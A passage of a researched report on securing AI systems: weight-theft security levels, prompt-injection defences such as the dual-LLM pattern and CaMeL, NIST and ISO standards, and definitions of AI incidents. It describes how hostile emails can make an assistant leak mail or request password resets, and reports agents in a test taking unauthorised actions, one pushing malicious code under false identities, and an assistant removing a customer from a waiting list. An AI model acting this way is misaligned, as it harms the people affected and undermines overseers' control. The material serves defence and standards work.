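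One recommendation that suits data poisoning well is that developers who train on public web pages should record each page's address and when they collected it. The UK government acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all. The record does not prevent an attack with 250 poisoned documents, but when someone reports a poisoned website, the developer can check whether the model was trained on its pages. Developers should also log changes to a model's standing instructions, since editing one sentence can alter a product's behaviour as much as new code.

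The government wrote the code partly as a draft for an international standard. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned it into a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted it as a European Standard that December. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps the thirteen principles with few changes of wording. It mainly changes their status, since national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. ETSI also relates the code's roles to those in the EU's AI Act, where a developer can be a "provider" and a system operator a "deployer". A companion document covers how to assess whether a system conforms. ETSI (2026) has announced a further report that will apply the principles to generative AI, including deepfakes and copyright.

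None of these documents covers agents in much detail. Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US addressed them in May 2026, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It mainly advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never to give them broad access, and to consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive task instead of automating it. It also advises them to start agents with limited permissions and extend these as they gain experience.

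The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also show how ordinary design mistakes become worse with agents. In one scenario, a company lets an agent handle customer support tickets and checks its permissions only at startup. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, and the agent can still use its permissions from startup to reach customers' accounts. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at every request would have stopped much of this. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this practice in 1975 and called it complete mediation.

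### Protecting model weights

A company that rents a model cannot protect the model's weights and does not need to, but for the company that trained the model, the weights are probably the most valuable file it owns. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), explains why. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of the training without paying for it and can remove any restrictions the developer placed on the model's use, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

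It helps defenders that weights are very large and that few people need to read all of them. Even most researchers can work through an interface that returns answers without exposing the weights. An intruder who can send data out at one gigabyte per second needs about 17 minutes to copy a one-terabyte model. If the developer physically limits the connection to one megabyte per second, the same theft takes more than eleven days, which gives monitoring staff a reasonable chance of noticing. SP 800-218A similarly advises developers to let people use weights only indirectly and to consider preventing all human access to them. But developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI.

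RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies, and reviewed known attacks. It found 38 distinct ways to steal weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. RAND then defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a developer could expect to stop.

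| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals who look for easy targets and make a moderate effort |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups, and insiders such as a dishonest employee |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by those same agencies |

Each level comes with a benchmark, a set of measures that RAND considers roughly sufficient. A company can therefore tell a government that it meets level 3, and the government can understand the claim without the company publishing its defences. However, the levels rest on RAND's estimates of which attackers could carry out which attacks, and these are rounded averages of the opinions of experts who sometimes disagreed sharply. The levels also cover only theft, so a level 5 data centre could still be running a poisoned model or an assistant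 that forwards confidential mail to strangers.

For the highest level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first version of a standard for data centres that could "plausibly" resist such attackers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a building for running finished models, with strict internal partitions and links that physically carry data in only one direction. Developers could build it with existing technology, but its limited connections and fixed software make it unsuitable for most commercial services. In July 2026 RAND also adapted its levels to research ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that these are harder to protect because a thief may need only a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

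### Designing a company assistant

Suppose a company wants an assistant that reads and answers questions about employees' mail and documents, sends messages, and opens IT helpdesk tickets. The company rents a model and builds the rest itself. Most of the design below applies the agencies' advice on agents, though no single document sets out the whole design.

The team begins with a threat model that lists what an attacker might want, such as contracts, passwords in old emails and the ability to write to colleagues in an employee's name. It then lists every place where an outsider can put text that the assistant will read: incoming mail, attachments, calendar invitations and shared documents. The team assumes that the model will sometimes follow instructions in that text, and works out the worst result. An assistant that can read private files, read strangers' text and send information out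 has all the capabilities that the EchoLeak attack needed. If the assistant can open helpdesk tickets, an email could make it request a reset of the finance director's password without reading any private files.

The next step is to limit the assistant's permissions. The assistant gets its own identity instead of using the employee's login. It can read only that employee's mailbox. The Australian Signals Directorate gives an email assistant that can write to any inbox as an example of excessive access. The assistant can create tickets but not approve, edit or close them, and its tickets are labelled so that helpdesk staff do not mistake them for the employee's own requests. Each permission is temporary, the system checks it at every use, and the assistant cannot change it. The drawback of these limits is that the assistant cannot answer a question whose answer is in a colleague's inbox.

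The team then keeps untrusted text away from the component that chooses the assistant's actions. This component, the planner, receives the employee's request. A separate component, the reader, processes emails and documents but has no tools. The reader can pass the planner only values in a fixed form, such as a date, an amount or one of six categories of request, so an instruction in a hostile email, such as "forward the contract to this address", cannot reach the planner. If an employee asks for a summary of an email, the reader's summary goes to the screen without passing through the planner. A hostile email can still cause the reader to produce a false date or a misleading summary.

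The designers decide which actions need a person's approval, because a model that decides for itself could be persuaded not to ask. The model can read and draft without approval, but the employee has to click to approve before it sends anything outside the company, attaches a file or requests access for someone. Ordinary software should fetch the actual recipient, message and attachments directly and show them in the approval window, because a description written by the model might leave out an important detail.

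An Australian case from August 2026 shows why approval matters even without an attacker. An AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the assistant could not undo it. The company's assistant could hold each outgoing message for a minute so the employee can cancel it. But too many requests for approval would make the check ineffective, since people who approve forty harmless messages a day soon stop reading them.

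By default, new users get an assistant that can read and draft but not send, and an administrator has to turn on anything more. The window that displays answers does not load outside images, which closes the route EchoLeak used to get data out. If a check fails or a request is ambiguous, the assistant stops and refers the request to a person. A small team with no access to sensitive documents uses the assistant first, and the company adds users and permissions only after reviewing what went wrong.

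An investigator must be able to reconstruct an action from the logs. For each action, the system records the employee's request, the emails and documents the assistant read, the versions of the model and its standing instructions, the exact command, and who approved it. The assistant has no permission to write to the logs or delete them, which partly answers Saltzer and Schroeder's objection to records that an intruder can alter. The logs will contain private correspondence, so they need access controls and a deletion date.

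Finally, the company records the provenance of its model and data, meaning where they came from and who has changed them. If it only rents the model, it cannot inspect or hash it, but it can ask the provider about training data and security tests, use a fixed version, and repeat its own attack tests before accepting a new version. For the documents that the assistant searches, the company records who added each file and when. A file from outside the company remains untrusted even after an employee copies it into an internal folder. Without these records, an attacker could get a hostile document treated as company policy by persuading someone to save it.

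### Limiting what injected text can cause

Filters that try to recognise malicious text have not withstood determined testing when used alone, so researchers have looked for system designs that stay safe even when the model is fooled. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six ways to enforce the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences.

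- Action selector: the model picks an action from a fixed menu and never sees the result. This is very safe but suits only simple tasks.
- Plan then execute: the model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. An email can then alter what a message says, though it cannot add a new action.
- Map-reduce: a separate model call handles each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. One hostile CV cannot affect the assessment of the others.
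- Dual LLM: a model with tools never sees untrusted text, and a model that reads such text has no tools. The reader and planner above follow this pattern.
- Code then execute: the model writes a short program for the task, and ordinary software runs it.
- Context minimisation: the system removes text that the model no longer needs, so that it cannot influence later steps.

The researchers apply the patterns to ten hypothetical products, including an email and calendar assistant. They find no pattern that protects an agent that can do anything, so designers have to decide which tasks their agent needs to do and limit it to those.

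Separating a reader from a planner does not prevent every attack. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send a price list to the supplier who requested it by email. The planner produces the correct plan: find the email, extract the address, fetch the file and send it. If an attacker wrote the email, the price list goes to the attacker's address even though nobody has changed the plan.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich that deals with this case. A model that sees only the employee's request writes a program in restricted Python. A second model, without tools, extracts values from untrusted text when the program needs them. A special interpreter runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against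 rules that people wrote beforehand, so the decision doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. In the price list example, the labels show that the address came from an outside email and that the file is confidential, so the interpreter either blocks the transfer or asks the employee.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of realistic tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, with prompt injections planted in the material the agent reads. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. A loss of seven percentage points is modest for protection that does not depend on predicting the next attack. CaMeL also needs more computation because it makes more model calls and sometimes has to correct its own programs.

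CaMeL's guarantee against prompt injection covers only actions and data flows that break the rules, so its value depends on those rules, which someone in the company has to write and keep up to date. A hostile email can still make the assistant summarise that email falsely. If the rules are too strict, employees receive constant requests for approval and may start accepting them all. Some useful tasks also conflict with the design. An employee who says "do whatever Maria's email asks" wants the email to determine the plan, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

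### Can a product be secure by design if prompt injection has no complete fix?

No product in which an LLM reads strangers' text currently meets CISA's goal of removing whole classes of flaw, so a vendor who calls one secure by design is promising more than anyone can deliver. The UK government writes that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" after an organisation has applied controls. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners expect input controls only to "partially mitigate" common risks, and they consider current methods for evaluating agents so immature that reliable validation is nearly impossible.

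Neither Lipner and Howard nor CISA used "secure by design" to mean free of flaws. Designers cannot yet remove the model's confusion, but they can prevent many of its consequences. An assistant with no permission to send mail cannot leak a contract by email, however an attacker words the instruction. The agencies likewise advise assuming unexpected behaviour from agents and putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

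This is a good reply for products whose makers accept the limits, but it does little for a vendor whose selling point is an assistant that reads everything, writes to anyone and never interrupts to ask. Each protection above takes away part of that selling point.

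## How have NIST, ISO and other standards been extended to AI?

NIST is adding AI to the documents that security teams already use instead of writing a separate security framework for it. It has drafted advice on applying the outcomes in the CSF to AI, started choosing controls for AI from SP 800-53, and announced a revision of SP 800-61, its incident response guide. ISO and IEC wrote a new standard for managing AI, but gave it the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001 so that organisations can run the two together.

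NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), the slides from a January meeting, lists what security staff had told the agency. They saw some new problems in AI but wanted NIST to build on existing frameworks and identify what had changed. They said chief information security officers, who run companies' security departments, were already busy with daily operations and could use help setting priorities. They also said security and AI specialists had little training in common and used different terms.

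### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST calls a version of the CSF for a particular group or technology a Community Profile. The 2025 revision of SP 800-61 is one, for incident response teams. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, drafted another for AI, which NIST released on 16 December 2025 as IR 8596. It is a preliminary draft, and they warn that it may change significantly. It has three focus areas:

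- Secure: protecting the AI systems an organisation builds or uses, including their models, agents, prompts, data and suppliers.
- Defend: using AI for security work, such as sorting through thousands of alerts, and managing the risks of doing so.
- Thwart: preparing for attackers who use AI, for instance to write convincing phishing emails or to run several stages of a break-in with agents.

An organisation that uses no AI at all still needs the third.

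The CSF divides its outcomes into 106 subcategories. The draft has a row for each, with one column of general advice and one for each focus area. Each row gives every focus area a proposed priority: 1 for high, 2 for moderate and 3 for "foundational", which Megas and colleagues say does not mean low. The priority indicates how soon to act, regardless of how hard the work is. The rows also list related documents, including the matching SP 800-53 controls. Where AI seems to change nothing, the entry reads "Standard cybersecurity practices apply."

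One example is PR.AA-01, the CSF outcome of managing identities and credentials. The general advice for it begins "Give AI systems unique and traceable identities and credentials". The outcome has priority 1 under Secure, because an organisation needs to be able to trace an action to the AI system that took it. It has priority 2 under Defend, where it concerns the agents that security teams use. It has priority 1 under Thwart because AI makes it easier for attackers to get hold of credentials, which makes the ordinary protections more important but calls for no new practice.

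PR.DS-10, which covers protecting data while a system is using it, has priority 1 in the Secure focus area. Megas and colleagues point out that an SQL query retrieves exactly the records its programmer specified, while an AI system that searches by meaning retrieves whatever seems related to the question, so its owner has less control over what it shares. They advise treating a model as at least as sensitive as the data it learned from and the data it can reach. PR.DS-02, which covers data travelling across a network, has priority 3 in all three focus areas and no AI advice, presumably because encryption works the same way whatever the data is for.

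In the tables' Secure column, Megas and colleagues add AI-specific advice for 28 of the 54 subcategories in Identify, Protect and Detect, and consider ordinary practice sufficient for the other 26. This suggests that about half of an existing programme in these areas needs little change, though the estimate is rough because the general column sometimes covers AI where the Secure column adds nothing.

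Some of those 26 entries look optimistic, including five of the six subcategories on analysing suspicious events, from combining evidence to declaring an incident. Investigators often struggle to reproduce what an AI system did, which suggests analysis needs new methods too.

Megas and colleagues assume that the organisation already has a security programme. They also leave "AI" undefined so that the Profile can cover language models, search engines and software that balances a power grid. This makes much of the advice very general. For example, they treat permissions as a high priority and write that AI systems "may need a new set of policies", but say little about what those policies should contain.

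### What readers wanted changed

NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) summarises more than 1,400 comments on the draft. Commenters supported the project but found the priorities unclear. They asked NIST to define the priority levels better, explain how it had assigned them, and say what it means when a subcategory has different priorities in different focus areas. Some wanted a fourth level for work that has to come before everything else.

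NIST considered four responses and prefers the most drastic, dropping the priorities. It argues that a hospital and a shop need different priorities, that any list will soon be out of date, and that an organisation may already use another CSF profile with conflicting priorities. NIST's lowest rating, "foundational", could also do harm, because a manager could cite it to justify refusing money for something essential. Incident response plans, for example, have priority 3 in Secure, yet that entry contains some of the draft's most specific advice on incidents: reduce the model's access, look for the cause in the logs, and restore earlier versions of the model and possibly its data.

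These objections are reasonable, but without priorities the Profile would no longer directly help security chiefs decide what to do first. NIST expects the remaining advice to inform that decision, but security chiefs would have to do most of the work themselves. Another of NIST's four options, rating how much AI changes each subcategory (minimal, significant or substantial), looks more useful. The ratings would depend less on the industry than priorities do, and an experienced team could go straight to the subcategories where its usual practices might fail.

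Readers also disliked the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Companies have different standards, and in a regulated industry the phrase might mean legal requirements. Some thought it could hide real differences between AI and other software. One proposal was to agree on minimum standards for things like logs, agents' privileges and the tests a system must pass after recovery.

NIST replies that AI often makes no practical difference. Encrypting model weights, for example, is like encrypting any other stored data. But the draft's row on maintaining and replacing software supports the critics, because its Secure column lists only ordinary practice. That is enough for the software libraries around a model, but patches often cannot fix the model itself. NIST now prefers the wording "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." This is more accurate, though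 a hurried reader may still think none exist.

Participants at the second workshop, in January 2026, made similar requests. NIST reports that they discussed how to keep the Profile stable and wanted consistent terms and worked use cases. In April and May, NIST held three online sessions. One covered agents and zero trust, an approach in which a system checks every request, even those from inside the organisation's network. Another covered formats more convenient than long printed tables.

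NIST planned to release the next version of the Cyber AI Profile by Megas and colleagues, the initial public draft, during 2026, but its page for the Profile still lists only the December 2025 version. *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), NIST's slides from the April session, lists a third workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final version.

### Control overlays

The Profile describes outcomes, but engineers also need to know which safeguards to install. NIST intends to provide this detail through control overlays. An overlay selects the SP 800-53 controls that matter for one kind of system, fills in details that the catalogue leaves open and explains how the controls apply. For example, an overlay for a company assistant could specify that the backups required by the ordinary backup control include the assistant's standing instructions and the documents it searches.

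NIST started the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project in 2025. In October 2026 it renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) to comply with the president's order on terminology. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed uses: adapting and using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI.

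NIST describes each use, assesses its risks, selects and adapts controls to manage them, and then looks for risks that existing controls do not cover. For predictive AI, it considers models that a company runs itself and models in the cloud, with either private data or input from the public. It takes the possible attacks from its own catalogue, *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

The last step would list the gaps in the older frameworks, which could help settle how well they fit AI. NIST expects the controls for AI to be "largely" similar to those for any other software. If so, the list will be short, at least for predictive AI. The frameworks would be harder to apply to agents, whose access needs are hard to predict.

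This cannot be tested yet, because NIST has published only a concept paper (August 2025) and an annotated outline (January 2026) for the overlays. The outline proposes content for an introduction, IR 8605, and for the predictive AI volume, IR 8605A (NIST, 2026). NIST's April slides schedule these two documents for 2026 and early 2027, along with volumes on generative AI, AI development and agents, in that order. NIST had originally aimed to release the first public draft early in the 2026 financial year, which began in October 2025. Use of the overlays will be voluntary.

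### The AI Risk Management Framework and the ISO standards

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. It is broader than the CSF, covering whether an AI system is accurate, safe, fair and explainable as well as secure. Its four functions are Govern (set policies and responsibilities), Map (work out what the system is for and whom it could harm), Measure (test it) and Manage (act on the results). For security, the AI RMF refers organisations to other NIST documents, including the CSF. A bank could use the AI RMF to check whether its lending model treats applicants fairly, and the CSF to check whether an outsider could tamper with the model.

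The preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile follows the structure of the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) throughout. *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* (Farmer, 2026) describes the Profile as a synthesis of the CSF and the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), but that is more an aim than a description of the draft. Megas and colleagues left references to the AI RMF for a later version because NIST was revising that framework under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST does not issue certificates for either framework.

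Organisations can be certified to ISO/IEC 27001, and the standard's requirements cover AI along with their other information. However, the 93 controls in its annex do not mention prompt injection or the poisoning of training data, so a company could earn the certificate after giving these attacks little thought. It could also leave its AI product outside the certificate's scope.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. The system is similar to the one in ISO/IEC 27001, but the organisation must also assess how its AI affects people and society. The standard's annex has 38 controls, including recording where data came from, keeping event logs and planning how to tell users about incidents. An outside auditor can certify the management system, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the auditors.

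An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that any particular model is accurate, fair or hard to attack. The standard also contains little technical security guidance, so a company will not learn from it how to protect model weights or stop a hijacked agent. But because it shares a structure with ISO/IEC 27001, a company already certified to that standard can reuse much of its routine for audits and management reviews.

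ISO/IEC 27090 addresses AI security more directly, with guidance on recognising and reducing threats specific to AI systems. It sets no requirements, so an auditor cannot certify anyone against it. Of the standards discussed so far, ETSI's comes closest to a security test for AI products, because its requirements apply to AI models and systems and it has a companion document on assessing them.

### What carries over, function by function

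The table below gives examples for each CSF function, mostly from the draft Profile. NIST does not sort its advice this way, so placing each example required judgement.

| CSF function | Ordinary practice carries over | Practice needs adapting | Little or no earlier counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Planning for the end of a supplier's contract | Reviewing more often how much risk to accept | Telling users how an AI system makes decisions and when it makes mistakes |
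| Identify | Listing hardware; handling reports of vulnerabilities | Listing models, agents and agents' permissions along with other software | Recording where training data came from and how developers altered it |
| Protect | Encrypting data in transit; controlling access to buildings | Giving each agent its own identity and few permissions | Limiting what a model reveals when it searches by meaning or repeats training data |
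| Detect | Monitoring buildings; combining logs from several sources | Tracking AI systems' network traffic separately from people's | Watching for hostile instructions in ordinary text |
| Respond | Notifying people about leaks of their personal data | Adding criteria for sorting and confirming reports about AI | Taking away a model's freedom to act alone while people continue to use it |
| Recover | Restoring ordinary files and servers | Restoring tested versions of a model together with its data and settings | Replacing a model when its earlier versions have the same flaw |

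The middle column probably contains most of the work. A company that already manages logins for people and programs can extend that system to agents, and most of the effort will go into finding out which agents it has. The last column is more of a research problem, since most of its entries have only partial or untested methods. Some of them still loosely resemble older problems. For example, investigators have looked for hostile instructions in office documents since those documents began to carry small programs called macros. Unlike a macro, which is recognisable as code, an instruction to an AI system can look like any other sentence.

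### The planned revision of SP 800-61

In November 2026 NIST published a report on its May workshop about AI incidents, along with a plan for further work. MeriTalk reports that NIST will update SP 800-61 and may split the new material into two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that could cause harm.

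Part A also extends existing documents. Stealing model weights violates confidentiality and poisoning training data violates integrity, so both fit the definition of an incident that responders already use. Responders keep the same role but need new techniques.

Part B would take NIST outside ordinary incident response. In slides for the May workshop, NIST lists several kinds of malfunction, including made-up answers, agents that meet a goal in a way nobody intended, and chatbots that encourage users' delusions or self-harm. All of these can happen even when every account, server and file is secure. The security team may have no authority to change how a chatbot talks, and is unlikely to include anyone who understands self-harm. NIST says Part B will focus on harm, particularly to national security and public safety. Writing it will require people from outside cybersecurity, which may be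 one reason it is still only a possibility.

Nelson, who presented the history of SP 800-61 at the workshop, pointed out that AI can play other roles in an incident. It can write better phishing messages for an attacker, or help a defender run a honeypot, a decoy system that lures attackers in. Part A will need to specify which of these roles it covers. A break-in that began with an AI-written email may need no special response, because the damage and the repair are the same whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

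NIST also plans guidance on incidents involving training data, agents, AI infrastructure and the supply chain. It may update SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs, to cover events in a model's lifecycle and the evidence investigators need. A new community of interest would share lessons, and a separate group would work on monitoring and containing highly capable agents. NIST set no deadlines for this work, and its last revision of SP 800-61 came thirteen years after the previous one.

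### Continuity and its costs

Extending existing standards to AI saves a lot of effort for an organisation with a working security programme, because its staff know the CSF's terms and its auditors have procedures for checking SP 800-53 controls. A separate AI framework would repeat much of what they already do. It might also encourage companies to give AI security to a separate team, which would be a mistake, since attacks such as EchoLeak combine prompt injection with ordinary web faults.

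Organisations without such a programme gain much less, because NIST assumes one in both the overlays and the Profile. A ten-person company that connects an agent to its customers' accounts would have to learn the CSF before it could understand the AI additions, and the draft Profile's tables alone fill more than seventy pages.

The number of documents is a problem even for experienced teams. A US company that trains and sells agents could reasonably consult the CSF, the Cyber AI Profile, SP 800-53, SP 800-218A, the AI RMF, SP 800-61, NIST's catalogue of attacks and two or three ISO standards. The documents also divide the work differently. The CSF has six functions, the AI RMF has four, and the October 2026 guidance on agents in training has five stages. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that NIST, NSA and CISA do link that guidance's practices to the CSF.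 In 2026 NIST also released a draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* says the draft makes security a shared responsibility of the data centre's operator, its tenants and the models' owners. The change from "AI" to "SI" is a smaller problem, but people who search for the old term may miss the newest documents.

The work is also slow. A year after the first overlay was due in draft, NIST had published only an outline of it. *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) covers a meeting held in April 2025 but was not published until August 2026, although NIST had posted some reflections on the meeting much earlier. Part of the delay comes from consulting the public at every stage. Reading 1,400 comments takes months, but those comments exposed faults in the priorities that NIST might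 otherwise have made permanent.

The delays and vague wording are more serious than the documents' voluntary status suggests. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and people suing a company may treat the Profile as a benchmark for reasonable care. SP 800-53, which some government contractors now have to follow, is a precedent. A company would struggle to show that it has met a benchmark made up of advice as vague as that it may need new policies.

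Writing a new framework would have meant facing the same unsolved problems, such as how to check an email for hidden instructions, and rewriting the ordinary half of security guidance as well, so none of this shows that one would have been better. NIST's order of work is easier to criticise. NIST started with predictive AI and left agents to its last planned volume, although agents fit the older frameworks worst and companies are already connecting them to email and payments. Until that volume appears, those companies will have to adapt SP 800-53 themselves, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate's more general advice on agents.

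## What counts as an AI incident?

An organisation's definition of an incident determines which team it calls, which plan that team follows and sometimes which laws apply. For AI, US agencies start from the two-part definition in federal law that SP 800-61 also uses. The first part covers events that threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority", and the second covers breaches of the law or of policies on security and acceptable use.

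### From the statute to AI

CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which the agency works with companies, adapted the first part of that definition in its 2025 playbook on AI. The adapted wording, reproduced in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), covers threats to an AI system, to any other system that the AI system enables or creates, and to information stored on any of these systems.

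The JCDC had used a narrower definition in 2024, at CISA's first exercise on AI incidents. According to SecurityWeek, an incident had to be serious enough to disrupt the AI system's behaviour and require someone to intervene. The playbook's definition has no such threshold. Secretly copying a model's weights doesn't disrupt the system's behaviour, so such a theft might not have qualified under the 2024 definition.

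The playbook's definition leaves out the statute's clause about breaking policies. Suppose an agent has permission to open personnel files for payroll and reads them to answer a manager's question about who is pregnant. It has used only the access it was given, so it is debatable whether it acted "without lawful authority", but it has almost certainly broken company policy. The older, general definition may therefore cover some misbehaviour by agents that the one written for AI does not.

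At NIST's May 2026 workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories. In an AI cybersecurity incident, someone attacks the AI system, and the JCDC's definition applies. In an AI-induced incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm without anyone compromising its security. The second category includes deliberate misuse, such as getting a model's help with a bioweapon, and malfunctions, such as made-up answers.

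Under the working definition, an attack counts as an incident as soon as it imminently threatens the system, but a malfunction counts only once it has caused harm. If a hospital's AI recommends a fatal dose and a pharmacist notices in time, no AI-induced incident has occurred, although the hospital should still investigate. NIST may also count only some harms, such as those to national security and public safety.

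### Control incidents and the Key Practices

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge, deliberately leaving them connected to the internet and turning off some safeguards. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in the real world across 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

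This does not fit either of NIST's categories well from the institute's point of view, because nobody had attacked its AI and the AI had harmed nobody. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA gave such events a name on 16 October 2026, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The document has three important definitions, which National Law Review sets out:

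- A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The measures in question are those that set the limits of the task or keep people in charge of it, and they may be explicit or implicit.
- A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.
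- An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any "adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. If an agent acts on a prompt injection, or on a backdoor that someone planted in its model, the agencies treat the action as instructed.

A control incident does not have to cause harm or involve hacking. The agencies' examples include moving physical machinery without authorisation, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments. Including implicit limits is sensible because no operator can list everything an agent should not do, but an operator may only realise that it had implied a limit after an agent has crossed it.

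The Key Practices are voluntary, and the agencies say they are not legal advice, but National Law Review expects the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they "may also apply" to deployers. CISA singled out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says the practices draw partly on NIST's experience of testing leading models.

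The document groups ten practices into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and install technical controls. 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test the monitors and protect them from the agents. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit or shut down the activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. |
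| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information with the public. |

For the preparation stage, the agencies tell operators to expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations. Operators should run each agent on single-use infrastructure and let it connect only to approved addresses, through a gateway they monitor. They should pay particular attention to any route by which an agent could copy model weights or run a model without being monitored. Before relying on these controls, operators should have both people and AI systems test them by attacking them, but should use AI attackers only where a stray agent could not harm critical systems.

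The organisational advice is closer to ordinary incident planning. It includes drills, a severity scale, a way for outsiders to report problems, and independent auditors. A training run or test should start or restart only after senior leaders have seen a risk assessment and accepted the risk. One assessment can cover several runs.

### Broader definitions

Organisations that track AI's effects on society count many more events as incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI directly or indirectly leads to harm. NIST's working definition of an AI-induced incident is very similar, but the OECD's list of harms includes violations of human rights and damage to communities and the environment. The OECD uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to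 harm, which would cover the hospital's near-fatal dose. It also collects cases from international news, which, as Eurasia Review notes, captures only part of what happens.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that began as a spreadsheet in 2018, is just as broad. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, its director, McGregor (2026), explains why it chose the word "incident". "Accidents" and "failures" left out intended harm, "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" were not events, and "crashes" and "recalls" were too specific. Anyone can submit a report, and people review each submission. In the keynote slides from the May workshop, which NIST hosts, researchers sorted the database's contents with a taxonomy that runs from privacy and fraud to misinformation, inequality and environmental harm. They warned that most incidents of AI harm go unreported.

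In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, likewise uses "AI incident" for both intentional attacks and unintentional failures, including discrimination and user error. This broad definition suits researchers studying which kinds of harm are growing, but it is much less useful to a security team that has to decide who should respond to an urgent incident.

McGregor now recommends specific terms such as "AI security incident" or "AI misuse incident". He sorts cases into attacks on AI, misuse that causes intentional harm, and accidents that cause unintentional harm. The last two split NIST's AI-induced category by intent. This seems an improvement because a provider can close a criminal's account but has to repair a faulty product. He points out that companies already cooperate on security, while records of their products' accidents could be used against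 them in liability cases. A company therefore has a reason to prefer some labels to others.

### Six cases

The table applies the US definitions to six cases. The last column is a judgement about who controls the affected system and can repair it.

| Case | AI cybersecurity incident? | AI-induced incident? | Control incident? | Who would probably lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals model weights | Yes | Only if someone uses them to cause harm | No, unless an agent took them uninstructed | The provider's security team |
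| An injected instruction makes an assistant leak mail | Yes | No | No | The deployer's security team, with the provider |
| A chatbot invents a refund policy | No | Only if NIST counts small financial harms | No | Customer service and lawyers |
| A criminal uses a model to break into firms | Arguable for the provider | Yes | No | The victims' security teams, and the provider's misuse team |
| An agent exceeds its task unprompted | Only if it endangers a system or its data | Only if it causes harm | Yes, if the action is significant | The team that runs the agent, with security staff |
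| A model provider has an outage | Only if someone attacked it | Only if it causes harm that NIST counts | No | The provider's engineers, and the deployer's continuity team |

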